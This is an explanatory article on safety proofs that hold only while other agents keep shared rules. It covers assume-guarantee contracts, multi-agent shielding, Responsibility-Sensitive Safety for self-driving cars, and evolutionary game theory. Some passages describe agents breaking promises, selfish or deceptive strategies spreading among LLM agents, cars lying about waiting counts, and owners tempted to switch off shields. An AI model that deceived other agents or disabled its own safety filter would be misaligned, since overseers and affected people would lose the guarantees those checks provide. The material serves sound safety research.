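# Safety guarantees for AI agents that depend on other agents following the same rules

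## What it means for safety to depend on other agents' rules

A conditional guarantee is a proof that an agent or a system is safe as long as other agents stay within stated limits. Researchers have built such proofs for self-driving cars and mobile robots, and are now trying to build them for software agents that run on large language models. Often the limits are a shared rule that the proof assumes every agent follows. A driver who crosses a junction at full speed on a green light similarly assumes that drivers on the other road will stop at red.

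A rule breaker is an agent that does not follow the shared rule, whether because of malice, self-interest, error or a different design. A mixed population contains both rule followers and rule breakers. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that produces the proofs, can establish what happens while every agent complies. Whether agents keep complying depends mostly on what they lose by following the rule and what happens to agents that ignore it. Evolutionary game theory provides the tools for studying this.

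### Agents, policies and proofs

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a robot, a trading program, or a language model that can send email. Its policy is a function that maps each situation to an action or to a probability for each available action. When several agents act together, their policies generate executions, which are sequences of situations and joint actions. A safety property is a condition that must hold throughout an execution, such as "no two cars ever touch". Any violation shows up after a finite number of steps, and later steps cannot undo it.

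A proof of safety has to cover every execution that the policies can generate. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses this standard and counts a policy as unsafe if it could lead to even one violation, however improbable. Testing can't meet this standard because it only samples executions. But a proof is always about a model of the world, and *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) points out that verification can rule out errors in the model and still leave open whether the model is realistic.

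The other agents are part of that model, so the proof needs an assumption about them. The usual form is "if the others satisfy A, this agent guarantees G". Computer scientists write this as ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩, where C is the agent or component, and call the pair (A, G) an assume-guarantee contract. The "if" is ordinary logical implication. In *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, an execution satisfies a contract exactly when A ⇒ G is true of it. An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so if another agent violates A, the contract still holds and a crash that follows doesn't refute the proof.

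### What a proof can assume about others

The least demanding assumption is a physical limit. Mitsch and colleagues let obstacles move in any way, as long as they stay below a known top speed V. Ignoring reaction time, a robot that travels at speed v and brakes at rate b stops in v/b seconds. It covers v²/2b in that time, while an obstacle can cover up to V·v/b. For example, a robot moving at 2 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared stops within 1 metre, while a person running at up to 3 metres per second can cover 3 metres. The robot must therefore start to brake while the gap is still at least 4 metres. The calculation holds whether or not the runner is hostile, but the robot has to be cautious and treat every nearby person as someone who might charge at it.

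Safety proofs are less conservative when they assume that other agents follow the same protocol. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) gives an example from driving. The method first computes all the space that another car could physically occupy, then removes whatever the traffic rules forbid, such as space the car could reach only by ignoring a no-passing sign. This gives a self-driving car a better chance of finding a safe path, but the guarantee covers only encounters with cars that obey the rules. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, recommends using traffic rules both to narrow predictions by assuming compliance and to forecast when another driver is about to break a rule.

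A proof can also assume that agents follow the rules with a stated probability. This suits agents built on language models, whose outputs are partly random. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) requires an agent to keep all its strict rules for a whole session with probability at least p. For softer rules, it tolerates a lapse if the agent recovers within k steps, again with probability at least p. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026) applies a similar idea to teams of learning agents, whose contracts list events that must occur with at least a given probability. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes contracts of this type for single language-model agents and describes extending them to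 several agents as the field's most important unfinished work.

When a system has several agents, their failures are not independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of one model, they failed together on 90.0% of the missions on which either failed. Suppose each agent breaks a rule on 10% of missions, and a safety proof tolerates one rule breaker but not two. If the failures were independent, both agents would fail on 1% of missions. With the measured overlap, both fail on about 9.5%. Correlated deviation, in which many agents break a rule together because they share a model, a context or a signal, can therefore invalidate a guarantee that seems sound when someone checks each agent separately.

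### A two-agent example

Adalat and colleagues use a small example to show why anyone would accept a guarantee that depends on other agents. Two agents each pick 0 or 1 at the same time. Only the pair (1,1) is unsafe, and the team earns the most from (1,0), where agent 1 picks 1 and agent 2 picks 0.

Suppose each agent must be safe whatever its partner does. Agent 1 can't pick 1, because agent 2 might pick 1 too, and agent 2 can't pick 1 for the same reason. Both always pick 0, so the team misses its best outcome even though that outcome is safe. If agent 2 instead promises always to pick 0, agent 1 can rely on that promise and pick 1.

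| Pair (agent 1, agent 2) | Safe? | Possible if each must be safe against any partner | Possible if agent 2 promises 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | yes | yes | yes |
| (1,0), the best outcome | yes | no | yes |
| (0,1) | yes | no | no |
| (1,1) | no | no | no |

A promise here is a software constraint. Each agent has a "shield", a filter that removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, and agent 2's shield removes action 1. The reasoning is circular because each agent keeps its promise on the assumption that the others keep theirs. Adalat and colleagues make this reasoning logically sound by checking the whole set of promises at once. They prove that the team stays safe as long as the shields allow every joint action.

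If agent 2 breaks the promise and picks 1 while agent 1 is relying on it, the result is (1,1), which is harmful. The theorem is still true, but it no longer guarantees safety because its condition has failed. The promise has also made the pair more fragile. When both agents were confined to 0, a single deviation by agent 2 produced (0,1), which is safe, so harm required two rule breakers, whereas now it requires only one. The team gets a better outcome when the promise is kept, but it has lost its margin for error. Even rare lapses add up. If agent 2 keeps its promise with probability 0.999 at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance that it keeps it for 1,000 steps is about 37%.

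Designers can't always avoid safety guarantees that depend on other agents following the rules. One of Adalat and colleagues' six test environments is a simulated warehouse where robots queue to deliver shelves. An unloaded robot violates the safety rule if it stays in the path of a robot carrying a requested shelf. In some queue positions, the two robots must make compatible moves in the same step, and the blocking robot has no action that is safe whatever the carrier does. In three of the six environments, no set of independent filters could enforce the chosen safety property, so the agents had to depend on one another or give up the property.

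Another option is to enforce the rules on agent 2 instead of trusting its promise to follow them. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) puts the agent inside a sealed environment, the Airlock, which runs a requested operation only after checking a mathematical proof that the operation respects the agreed contract. The constraints hold even if the agent is malicious, but the Airlock and the formal descriptions of the agent's tools must be trustworthy. This is stronger than relying on goodwill, but the paper develops it for one agent under one contract. It gives no control over outside agents whose actions never pass through an Airlock, and conditional guarantees are mostly about such agents.

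### Blameless agents and harmful outcomes

When agent 2 breaks its promise, the harm occurs even though agent 1 has done nothing wrong. "This agent never causes harm" and "no harm occurs" are different safety properties, and the first is much easier to prove.

Mitsch and colleagues distinguish several versions of safety for robots. Passive safety means that the robot never hits anything while it is moving, so any collision happens because something ran into it after it had stopped. A passively safe robot can still be dangerous, for instance if it stops directly in front of a fast vehicle. Passive friendly safety also requires the robot to leave other agents enough room to brake, which requires assumptions about their brakes and reaction times. The other agents must still brake to avoid a collision. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022), a review, describes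 a legal counterpart. A developer verifies the car's planned path only against drivers who obey every traffic rule, and claims "legal safety" on the ground that the car then carries no liability for a collision. That may satisfy an insurer, but a passenger can't tell from it how likely a collision is on a road where some people speed.

Certifying every agent separately does not help either. Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove this in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* with two families of agents. A sender numbered k sends the number k to its partner and stops. A receiver numbered k runs a dangerous program if it receives the number k, and otherwise does nothing. Each agent is harmless alone, and a sender and receiver are dangerous together only if their numbers match.

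Suppose a regulator wants a list of approved agents such that a pair is safe exactly when both members are on the list. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four belong on the list. But sender 1 and receiver 1 are dangerous together, so no such list can exist. The regulator could ban all receivers, which would be safe but would also exclude many harmless pairs. This is the same loss as in the two-agent example, where agents that had to be safe against everyone could never pick 1.

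### When breaking the rule pays

Adalat and colleagues study teams whose members all work for the same total reward, so agent 2 gains nothing by breaking its promise. Agents that work for different people or companies are often in another position. The standard model of that position is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating can stand for keeping a shared rule and defecting for breaking it. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player earns:

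| | The other keeps the rule | The other breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule | 3 | 0 |
| Break the rule | 5 | 1 |

A player earns more by breaking the rule whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other complies and 1 instead of 0 if the other doesn't. Yet two rule breakers earn 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by complying. Breaking the rule also earns more in a larger population. If 90% of agents keep the rule and agents meet at random for a single round, a rule follower earns 2.7 on average and a rule breaker earns 4.6.

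These payoffs measure what an agent or its owner gains, not safety. A violation can be profitable and harmless, or dangerous to everyone, including the agent that commits it. The prisoner's dilemma matters for conditional guarantees when following the rules keeps others safe but lowers the agent's own payoff.

### Why selection applies to AI agents

A higher payoff makes rule breaking more common only if successful agents become more numerous or others imitate them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes how this happens with AI. Training adjusts a model towards behaviour that scores well. After release, developers and users keep or copy the systems that perform well for them and discard or replace the rest. Software is easy to duplicate, so a successful design can spread to a very large number of instances.

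Strategies can spread among AI agents even if the agents don't want to survive or understand the game. *Discrete Event Population Updates* (2026) explains that evolutionary game theory drops the assumption that players work out their best strategy, and instead tracks how strategies spread according to their relative success. In its best-known equation, the replicator equation, a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. In the field's main sense of stability, a strategy is stable if no rare alternative can displace it once nearly everyone uses it.

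Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users of AI assistants. The assistants played games using strategies that three language models had written in advance, some under instructions to favour the group and some under instructions to be selfish. After each generation of play, every user looked at one other user, chosen at random, and was more likely to copy that user's model and instructions if that user had earned more. One of the games was a public goods game, in which the players' contributions are doubled and split equally among the whole group. A player who contributes one unit gets back half a unit in a group of 4, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64.

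After 2,000 generations of the public goods game in groups of 64, only 11% of users still had group-minded assistants, and total welfare was 4% of the way from the worst possible result to the best. In groups of 4, the figures were 40% and 65%. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperators, who then do so well that others copy them. They treat the results as a sign of risk, not a forecast, because users in the simulation choose assistants by payoff alone, without regard to factors such as brand loyalty or the cost of switching.

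Whether selfish agents win depends on the game. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) raises the concern that deployed agents could drift towards exploitation, whatever their original objectives, if deceptive strategies earn higher payoffs. In its simulations, a cooperative type of agent did well in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but agents that simply maximised their payoff took over in a different game.

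The comparison with biology has limits. Hammond and colleagues note that AI systems can change much faster than organisms, because developers can retrain them and rewrite or recombine their parts. One company can also change the behaviour of every copy of its model in a single update, which could restore a rule that selection was eroding or remove one it had favoured. Evolutionary models are therefore most informative about how payoffs change a population when nobody intervenes.

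### Two questions about any shared rule

Anyone who relies on a conditional guarantee needs to know whether the shared rule persists, meaning that it stays common when some agents can gain by breaking it. They also need to know whether enough agents comply for the proof to apply. That depends on the proof's tolerated share, the largest proportion of rule breakers at which the guarantee still holds.

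A rule can persist in a population without being followed widely enough to support a safety guarantee. In one of the games that Willis and colleagues simulated, where players harvest a shared resource in groups of 4, 56% of users ended with group-minded assistants and welfare reached 91%. That is a success for cooperation by the standards of evolutionary game theory. But if the selfish assistants counted as rule breakers, they would make up 44% of the population, and a safety proof that allows at most one third to be rule breakers would not apply. Proofs that require every agent to comply are even harder to satisfy. If 99% of a large population complies and agents meet in random groups of 50, about four in ten groups contain at least one rule breaker.

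## Proofs for driving: no collisions if every car complies

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is a widely used conditional guarantee for self-driving cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Their 2017 paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, defines a set of driving rules and proves that no collisions occur if every road user follows them.

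"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues for a proof because test drives can't supply enough evidence. It estimates that human driving leads to a fatal accident about once in a million hours, and that the public would expect self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing this statistically would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated whenever the planning software changed.

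RSS is a mathematical reading of the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It has five rules:

1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you right of way, and never take it by force.
4. Be careful where you can't see well.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

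Under the third rule, for example, a car with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if it has room to stop.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) restates RSS as an assume-guarantee contract. Each car may assume that the others drive responsibly, and must drive responsibly itself so that they can rely on it. For each type of traffic situation, RSS gives a condition that software can check from current positions and speeds, and a manoeuvre that avoids a collision if the car begins it while the condition holds. The car therefore doesn't need to predict exactly what the others will do.

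### The safe distance

In the simplest case, one car follows another along a single lane and neither reverses. The worst that can happen is that the front car suddenly brakes hard while the rear car is still accelerating, and the rear car then brakes more gently than the front one. The safe distance d is the gap that is just large enough for this case:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

- v is the rear car's speed and u is the front car's speed.
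- ρ is the response time, the longest the rear car may take to start braking.
- a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during the response time.
- b is the minimum braking that the rear car must apply afterwards.
- B is the maximum braking that the front car may apply.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, and the third is the distance it covers while braking. The last term is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

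Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The response time is 1 second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 21 metres before it brakes, reaching 22 metres per second. It needs another 60.5 metres to stop, for a total of 81.5 metres. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is 56.5 metres.

If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops within 20 metres and the rear car needs a gap of 61.5 metres. A rear car that left only 56.5 metres and then did the worst the rules allow would hit the front car at about 23 km/h. The proof no longer rules out a crash, but a crash isn't inevitable. If the rear car holds its speed during the response time instead of accelerating, it stops 6.5 metres behind the front car.

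### Why the rear car never hits the front car

In RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than the safe distance. The rear car must then make a "proper response". During the response time it may do anything except accelerate faster than a. After that it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe.

The proof starts with one episode of braking in which both cars do the worst the rules allow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that B is larger than b, so if the two cars ever reach the same speed, the front car is slower from then on and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at either the start or the end of the episode. The cars aren't touching at the start, and the formula ensures that they don't collide by the end.

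Induction extends the result to a whole journey. The rear car sets off only when the gap is safe, so the gap must become unsafe before the rear car can hit the front car. As soon as that happens, the rear car begins its proper response, which prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. If it has stopped, it waits until the gap is safe. The same argument then applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe.

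*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, shows that if the starting gap is any smaller than the formula requires, the worst case ends in a collision.

### From two cars to "utopia"

On a road with several lanes, two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car must brake if it closed in from behind, or stop drifting if it drifted towards its neighbour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply the same induction to every pair of cars and conclude that no cars collide if all of them respond properly. They call this result "utopia" and extend it to junctions, pedestrians and vehicles hidden from view.

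The no-collision result depends on every car complying, as the case of a hidden vehicle shows. Suppose a car is following another on a motorway, and the front car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle that the follower couldn't see. To be safe whatever the front car does, the follower would need enough room to stop completely. At 30 metres per second, with braking of 10 metres per second squared, that is 45 metres, and motorway drivers commonly leave much less. RSS instead lets the follower assume that the front car is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead of it. If the front car isn't, the follower may hit the stationary vehicle even though neither of them broke a rule.

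Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that absolute safety is impossible when some drivers don't comply. A car in the middle lane with traffic on every side can't avoid a collision if a neighbouring car swerves into it, and it can avoid such positions only by staying off the road. They therefore aim only for a car that never causes an accident.

The utopia result holds only if every car follows the rules. The guarantee against hitting the car in front is less fragile, because on a single lane it depends only on that car's behaviour. The fifth rule adds some protection when another driver fails to respond properly. A compliant car must then brake or swerve out of the way if it can do so without breaking its obligations to others, but such a manoeuvre may not exist.

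One way to reduce the number of rule breakers is to build the rules into human-driven cars. *Vision Zero* (2019) proposes a system for all modern cars that would keep them out of dangerous situations, whereas automatic emergency braking acts only at the last moment. The paper presents this system as an alternative to lower speed limits, noting that a cut from 50 to 30 km/h lengthens journeys by 66%.

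### How cautious should the assumptions be?

The rear car can't know how good the front car's brakes are, so someone has to choose a value for B. A high value covers more vehicles but requires larger gaps. If B is infinite, the last term of the formula vanishes and the rear car must treat every car ahead as standing still. The safe gap in the example then rises from 56.5 to 81.5 metres. If cars are 5 metres long and keep exactly the safe gap, this reduces a lane's capacity from about 1,170 cars an hour to about 830.

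*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends assuming a finite limit on how hard the car in front will brake. To be safe behind any vehicle, a self-driving car would always have to follow as if the one in front had a racing car's brakes, which would slow traffic and annoy other drivers. The paper also notes that people make the same kind of assumption when they drive.

The other parameters matter as much as B. Hasuo quotes sample values with a response time of only 0.3 seconds. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which analyses drone recordings of German motorways, chooses values that roughly reproduce a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h, its values give a gap of about 48 metres. The table compares the gaps that these choices require when both cars travel at 20 metres per second.

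| Parameters | ρ (s) | a (m/s²) | b (m/s²) | B (m/s²) | Safe gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1.0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 56.5 |
| Harder front braking | 1.0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 61.5 |
| No limit on front braking | 1.0 | 2 | 4 | none | 81.5 |
| Short response time | 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 34.1 |
| German motorway values | 0.6 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 32.0 |

A car that keeps a gap of 32 metres is compliant under one set of values and dangerously close under another. Two manufacturers could therefore both claim to follow RSS while relying on different promises. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, which could differ for human drivers and for wet or icy roads. Hasuo notes that RSS has featured in work towards IEEE 2846, an industry standard on the assumptions in such safety models.

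Even if everyone agreed on the numbers, they would not be correct for every road. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) finds that road and vehicle conditions vary so much that it is hard to guarantee safety and still leave a car reasonably free to drive. In the worked example, if a wet road cuts the rear car's braking from 4 to 3 m/s², the safe gap grows from 56.5 to 76.7 metres. A car that always assumes a wet road will obstruct traffic, but if it assumes a dry road, it has no guarantee in the rain. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts RSS to cars that hand some driving functions to remote computers, which can delay the car's response. In the example, each extra tenth of a second adds about 3.3 metres to the safe gap.

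*SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts how traffic will move, estimates the RSS parameters from the recorded movements of surrounding vehicles. This makes its predictions more realistic and less cautious. But these estimates are a weaker basis for a proof, because a driver who has only braked gently so far may still brake hard when a child runs into the road.

### What the sensors miss

A car can follow RSS even if a neural network that nobody can verify does most of the driving. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which the unverified system drives while the gap is safe. When the gap becomes unsafe, a simpler controller takes over, carries out the proper response, and returns control once the gap is comfortably safe again.

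The backup controller still depends on sensors to detect the car in front. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) objects that RSS can't guarantee even its first rule if they fail to do so. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing as a separate problem and propose that at least two independent systems should be able to detect every object. They estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate the sensing, instead of a billion. If two systems each failed once in 100,000 hours, and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. They would fail together far more often than that if fog could blind both at once.

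The online essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* presents RSS as a practical example of provable safety. One commenter objected that roads can be slippery, software can misread a road's layout and pedestrians don't follow RSS, so the theorem describes an unrealistically simple world. The author replied that the claim was only that a compliant car doesn't cause accidents, and corrected a sentence that had overstated it.

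RSS covers pedestrians, but it makes assumptions about them. On a residential street they have priority, and a car must be able to stop at least 50 centimetres from someone standing in the road. A car with a green light may assume that a pedestrian on the pavement will wait. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, RSS doesn't hold the car responsible.

Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, argued in the same discussion that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because no system can recognise every situation that differs from what it knows. He suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions. The author agreed and changed the essay's title. Estimating how often real traffic meets the assumptions requires evidence such as the crash records of driverless cars.

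### Who is to blame

RSS also assigns responsibility for a crash to whoever failed to make the proper response. Hasuo sees this as useful even where crashes still happen, because unclear liability discourages companies from deploying self-driving cars.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated part of RSS into a formal logic of obligations and found a consequence they considered unacceptable. RSS checks a car against each of its neighbours separately and ignores interactions between the neighbours. If a car repeatedly brakes for no reason, the car behind may brake too and be hit by a third car. The first car is not at fault under RSS, even though it could have prevented the crash and chose not to, which in their logic amounts to bringing it about.

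Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues check cars in pairs because each neighbour then sets a limit on how fast the car may accelerate, and the car can satisfy every limit by obeying the strictest. If RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached quickly from behind, that could conflict with its duty to brake for the car in front. The flaw that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas identify is harmless if every car complies, because the third car would have left enough room to stop. It matters on roads with rule breakers, where questions of blame are most likely to arise.

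*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) criticises RSS for assigning responsibility without explicitly considering causation. It proposes measuring how much one agent's action reduces another's collision-free options, compared with what the first agent would normally have done. A robot that cuts across a pedestrian's path and removes half of the pedestrian's safe options scores 0.5. The measure has trouble when several agents misbehave together. If two agents accelerate towards a third standing between them, each scores zero, because the other would have hit the third anyway. George and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a theory of group responsibility.

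### A protocol that also proves progress

A proof of safety alone doesn't show that a set of rules is usable, since cars that never move also never collide. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out that the third rule, read literally, could bring traffic to a standstill, because it forbids cars to take right of way but doesn't require any car to give it. In *Rules of the Road* (2020), Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) designed a protocol and proved both safety and progress for it.

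The cars move in steps on a grid of streets with traffic lights. Each car's backup plan is to brake as hard as it can until it stops. Cars further ahead choose their actions first, and those behind respond. No car may take an action that causes a collision or leaves any car without a safe backup plan. If every car has a safe backup plan at the start of a step, the protocol ensures that every car still has one at the end, so by induction the cars never collide. This resembles the RSS proof, with the backup plan in place of the safe distance.

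Progress depends on how cars settle conflicts over lane changes. Each car counts the steps it has gone without moving forward, and the car with the highest count wins. The losers must carry straight on or brake. A waiting car therefore gets its turn eventually.

The progress proof applies only in sparse traffic, because cars can get stuck in a loop in which each waits for the next. To rule this out, Cai and colleagues require the number of cars in the whole network to be at least two fewer than the number of grid points in its smallest loop, not counting junctions. If the smallest loop has 20 such points, the proof covers at most 18 cars. They acknowledge that the limit is conservative. In 300 simulated runs on three maps, with more cars than the limit allows, they saw no collisions or deadlocks. After 250 steps, an average of 77% of cars had reached their destinations on a straight road,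 but only 36% and 43% on two maps of city blocks. New cars kept entering during the runs, so some had little time to arrive.

The Caltech protocol's result is stronger than that of RSS, but it requires more from the other cars. RSS treats each vehicle as a black box and limits only how it moves. The Caltech protocol also requires cars to share their intentions and waiting counts without communication errors. It assumes that all cars have the same dynamics and that there are no pedestrians or cyclists. Phan-Minh (2019), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles*, had argued that a common behavioural contract would make self-driving cars more predictable to one another, but recognised that these cars would have to share the road with people until all transport was automated.

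Cars also have a reason to exaggerate their waiting counts, because a higher count would win them more lane changes and let them arrive sooner. If a car gave every other car the same false count, the cars would still not collide, because the safety proof holds for any set of counts. But honest cars could wait far longer than they should, and the proof of progress would no longer apply. A car that lied about where it was going to move could cause a crash.

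## Proofs for groups of software agents that rely on each other's contracts

The designers of the driving rules calculated braking distances by hand. For groups of software agents, a computer can work out which actions each agent's shield, or filter, should block. Shielding works however the agent chooses its actions, so an agent can learn by trial and error while shielded.

The computer builds a shield from a model with a finite number of states and a list of the unsafe ones, working backwards from that list. A state is hopeless if it is already unsafe, or if every available action could lead to a hopeless state. The shield permits only actions that can't lead to a hopeless state. For example, a car that is 5 metres from a wall and needs 10 metres to stop is already in a hopeless state, even though it hasn't hit anything yet, so the shield has to intervene earlier.

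One central shield could control a whole group, but the agents would have to communicate constantly, and the number of states multiplies with each agent. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to compute a central shield for three cars in a single lane but stopped after 12 hours with less than 3% of the work done.

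The alternative is to split the group's safety requirement into one promise per agent, chosen so that the requirement holds whenever every agent keeps its promise. Each agent then has its own shield, which enforces only that agent's promise. On a reduced version of the three-car problem, a central shield took 78 minutes to compute and separate shields took 3 seconds.

### Promises in a fixed order

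Separate shields often don't exist unless the agents can rely on one another. In the main test by Brorholt and colleagues, ten cars follow each other. The front car drives at random, and a separate agent controls each of the other nine. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. The obvious promise for each agent is to keep a safe gap to the car ahead, but most of the agents can't guarantee this alone. In the model, two cars that collide stop permanently, so a car that is hit from behind loses control of the gap in front of it.

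The solution is to order the agents from back to front. Nothing is behind the last car, so its guarantee doesn't depend on any other car's. The proof for the next car can assume that the last car won't hit it, the proof for the third can use the guarantees of the two cars behind it, and so on. Each step assumes only guarantees that are already proved, so the reasoning isn't circular. The computer found a suitable shield in 6.5 seconds, and the same design worked for all nine agents.

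A fixed order also limits how much of the proof fails when an agent breaks the rules. If the fifth agent in the order breaks its promise, the first four can still keep theirs, because their proofs hold for anything the fifth does that the model permits. The proofs for the sixth agent onwards no longer apply.

The order isn't always as obvious as it is in a line of cars. Brorholt and colleagues also modelled a chemical plant with ten storage tanks, two of which must never run dry. One of those two has an outside supplier that can't meet peak demand alone, so its agent can promise a steady supply only if the agents for the tanks that feed it promise to keep them from running dry. The designers had to add that promise themselves, and Brorholt and colleagues call finding suitable promises "an art".

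Shields can also reduce performance. The car agents' goal was to keep the gaps small, and Brorholt and colleagues compared them with unshielded agents that were given a large penalty for unsafe gaps. The best unshielded agents had a score 36% lower (lower is better) than the best shielded ones, because they drove very close together and risked a crash. The two groups learned by different methods, so the shields may not explain the whole difference. But an owner who cared only about the score would have had a reason to switch the shield off.

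### Why circular promises can fail

In some groups, no order lets each agent's proof rely only on the contracts of agents already verified. For example, two robots that share a warehouse may each need the other to give way at different moments, so each robot's proof depends on the other's contract.

This kind of reasoning is easy to get wrong. Suppose two trading programs hold the same share, and analysts prove that program 1 never sells if program 2 never sells, and that program 2 never sells if program 1 never sells. This doesn't prove that neither program ever sells, because both statements are also true of two programs that sell in the first minute. When both programs sell, the condition in each statement is false, so the statement still holds. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this problem by adopting a fixed order.

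Adalat and colleagues allow circular promises but check all of them together, in a model of the whole group. The computer proceeds as follows:

1. List every state of the environment, together with a record of whether each agent's promise is still intact.
2. Cross out every state in which an agent has broken its promise.
3. Cross out every state for which no set of filters works. A set of filters works if it leaves each agent at least one action, and if every combination of permitted actions leads only to states still on the list.
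4. Repeat step 3 until the list stops changing.

Mathematicians call the final list a fixed point because another round of the procedure would leave it unchanged. The computer certifies the contract if the starting state is still on the list and the promises together imply the group's safety requirement.

For example, suppose two robots are waiting on opposite sides of a narrow doorway. A robot that sets off can't stop, and it reaches the doorway one step later. The computer first crosses out the state in which both robots are in the doorway. It then crosses out the state in which both are approaching, because a collision is unavoidable even though neither has broken a promise yet. When both are waiting, the check rejects filters that let either robot set off, because both might go at once. It accepts filters that let robot A set off but make robot B wait.

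The proof that certified contracts are safe is an induction, like the proofs for driving. The group starts in a state on the list, and its state stays on the list as long as every agent obeys its filter. No promise is broken in any listed state, so all the promises hold throughout. The proof avoids the trading programs' problem because it has a starting point and because the computer has checked every combination of permitted actions.

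### What the tests found

Adalat and colleagues had a computer generate candidate contracts from simple logical formulas and certify those that passed. The learning agents then tried certified contracts and favoured those that earned the team the most. The table shows the search results for the six test environments.

| Environment | What the agents must avoid | Contracts checked | Contracts certified | Do independent filters exist? |
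|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line of cars | Gaps that are too small or too large | 12,001 | 22 | yes |
| Trains on a single track | Deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | yes |
| Food collection | Trying to load an item without enough help | 4,097 | 390 | yes |
| Routes on a grid | Blocking another agent's reserved route | 4,097 | 81 | no |
| Warehouse queue | Blocking a robot that carries a requested shelf | 1,369 | 16 | no |
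| Doors and pressure plates | Leaving a teammate with no way back | 2 | 1 | no |

In the last environment, two agents stand on plates that hold doors open while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. If it must be safe whatever its teammates do, it can't go through either door, because a teammate might step off a plate. The certified contract requires both teammates to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal.

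Where independent filters existed, the team earned more reward with contracts, almost as much as a team under central control. A stricter contract sometimes works better than the one that permits the most actions, because it can make it easier for agents that learn separately to settle on a joint plan.

Most candidate contracts failed. In the line of cars, the computer certified about one in 550. A candidate fails if its promises are too weak to imply the safety requirement or if no filters can enforce them. People might write better candidates than a computer that works through formulas systematically, so these rates don't measure how often a carefully designed contract would fail.

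The tests were also small. Five of the environments had two controlled agents and the sixth had three. The check covers the states of the whole group, so the number of states grows in the same way that made a central shield impractical for Brorholt and colleagues. Adalat and colleagues also tested a line of three cars, but with speeds from 0 to 2 and gaps of up to 20. The version for which the central shield was impractical had speeds from −10 to 20 and gaps of up to 200. Circular contracts can handle groups that have no natural order, but these tests don't show that they work for large groups.

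### When one agent ignores its filter

The safety theorem for circular contracts holds only if no agent ever takes a forbidden action. A single forbidden action may put the group in a state that the computer crossed out, and the theorem then no longer guarantees the safety of any agent.

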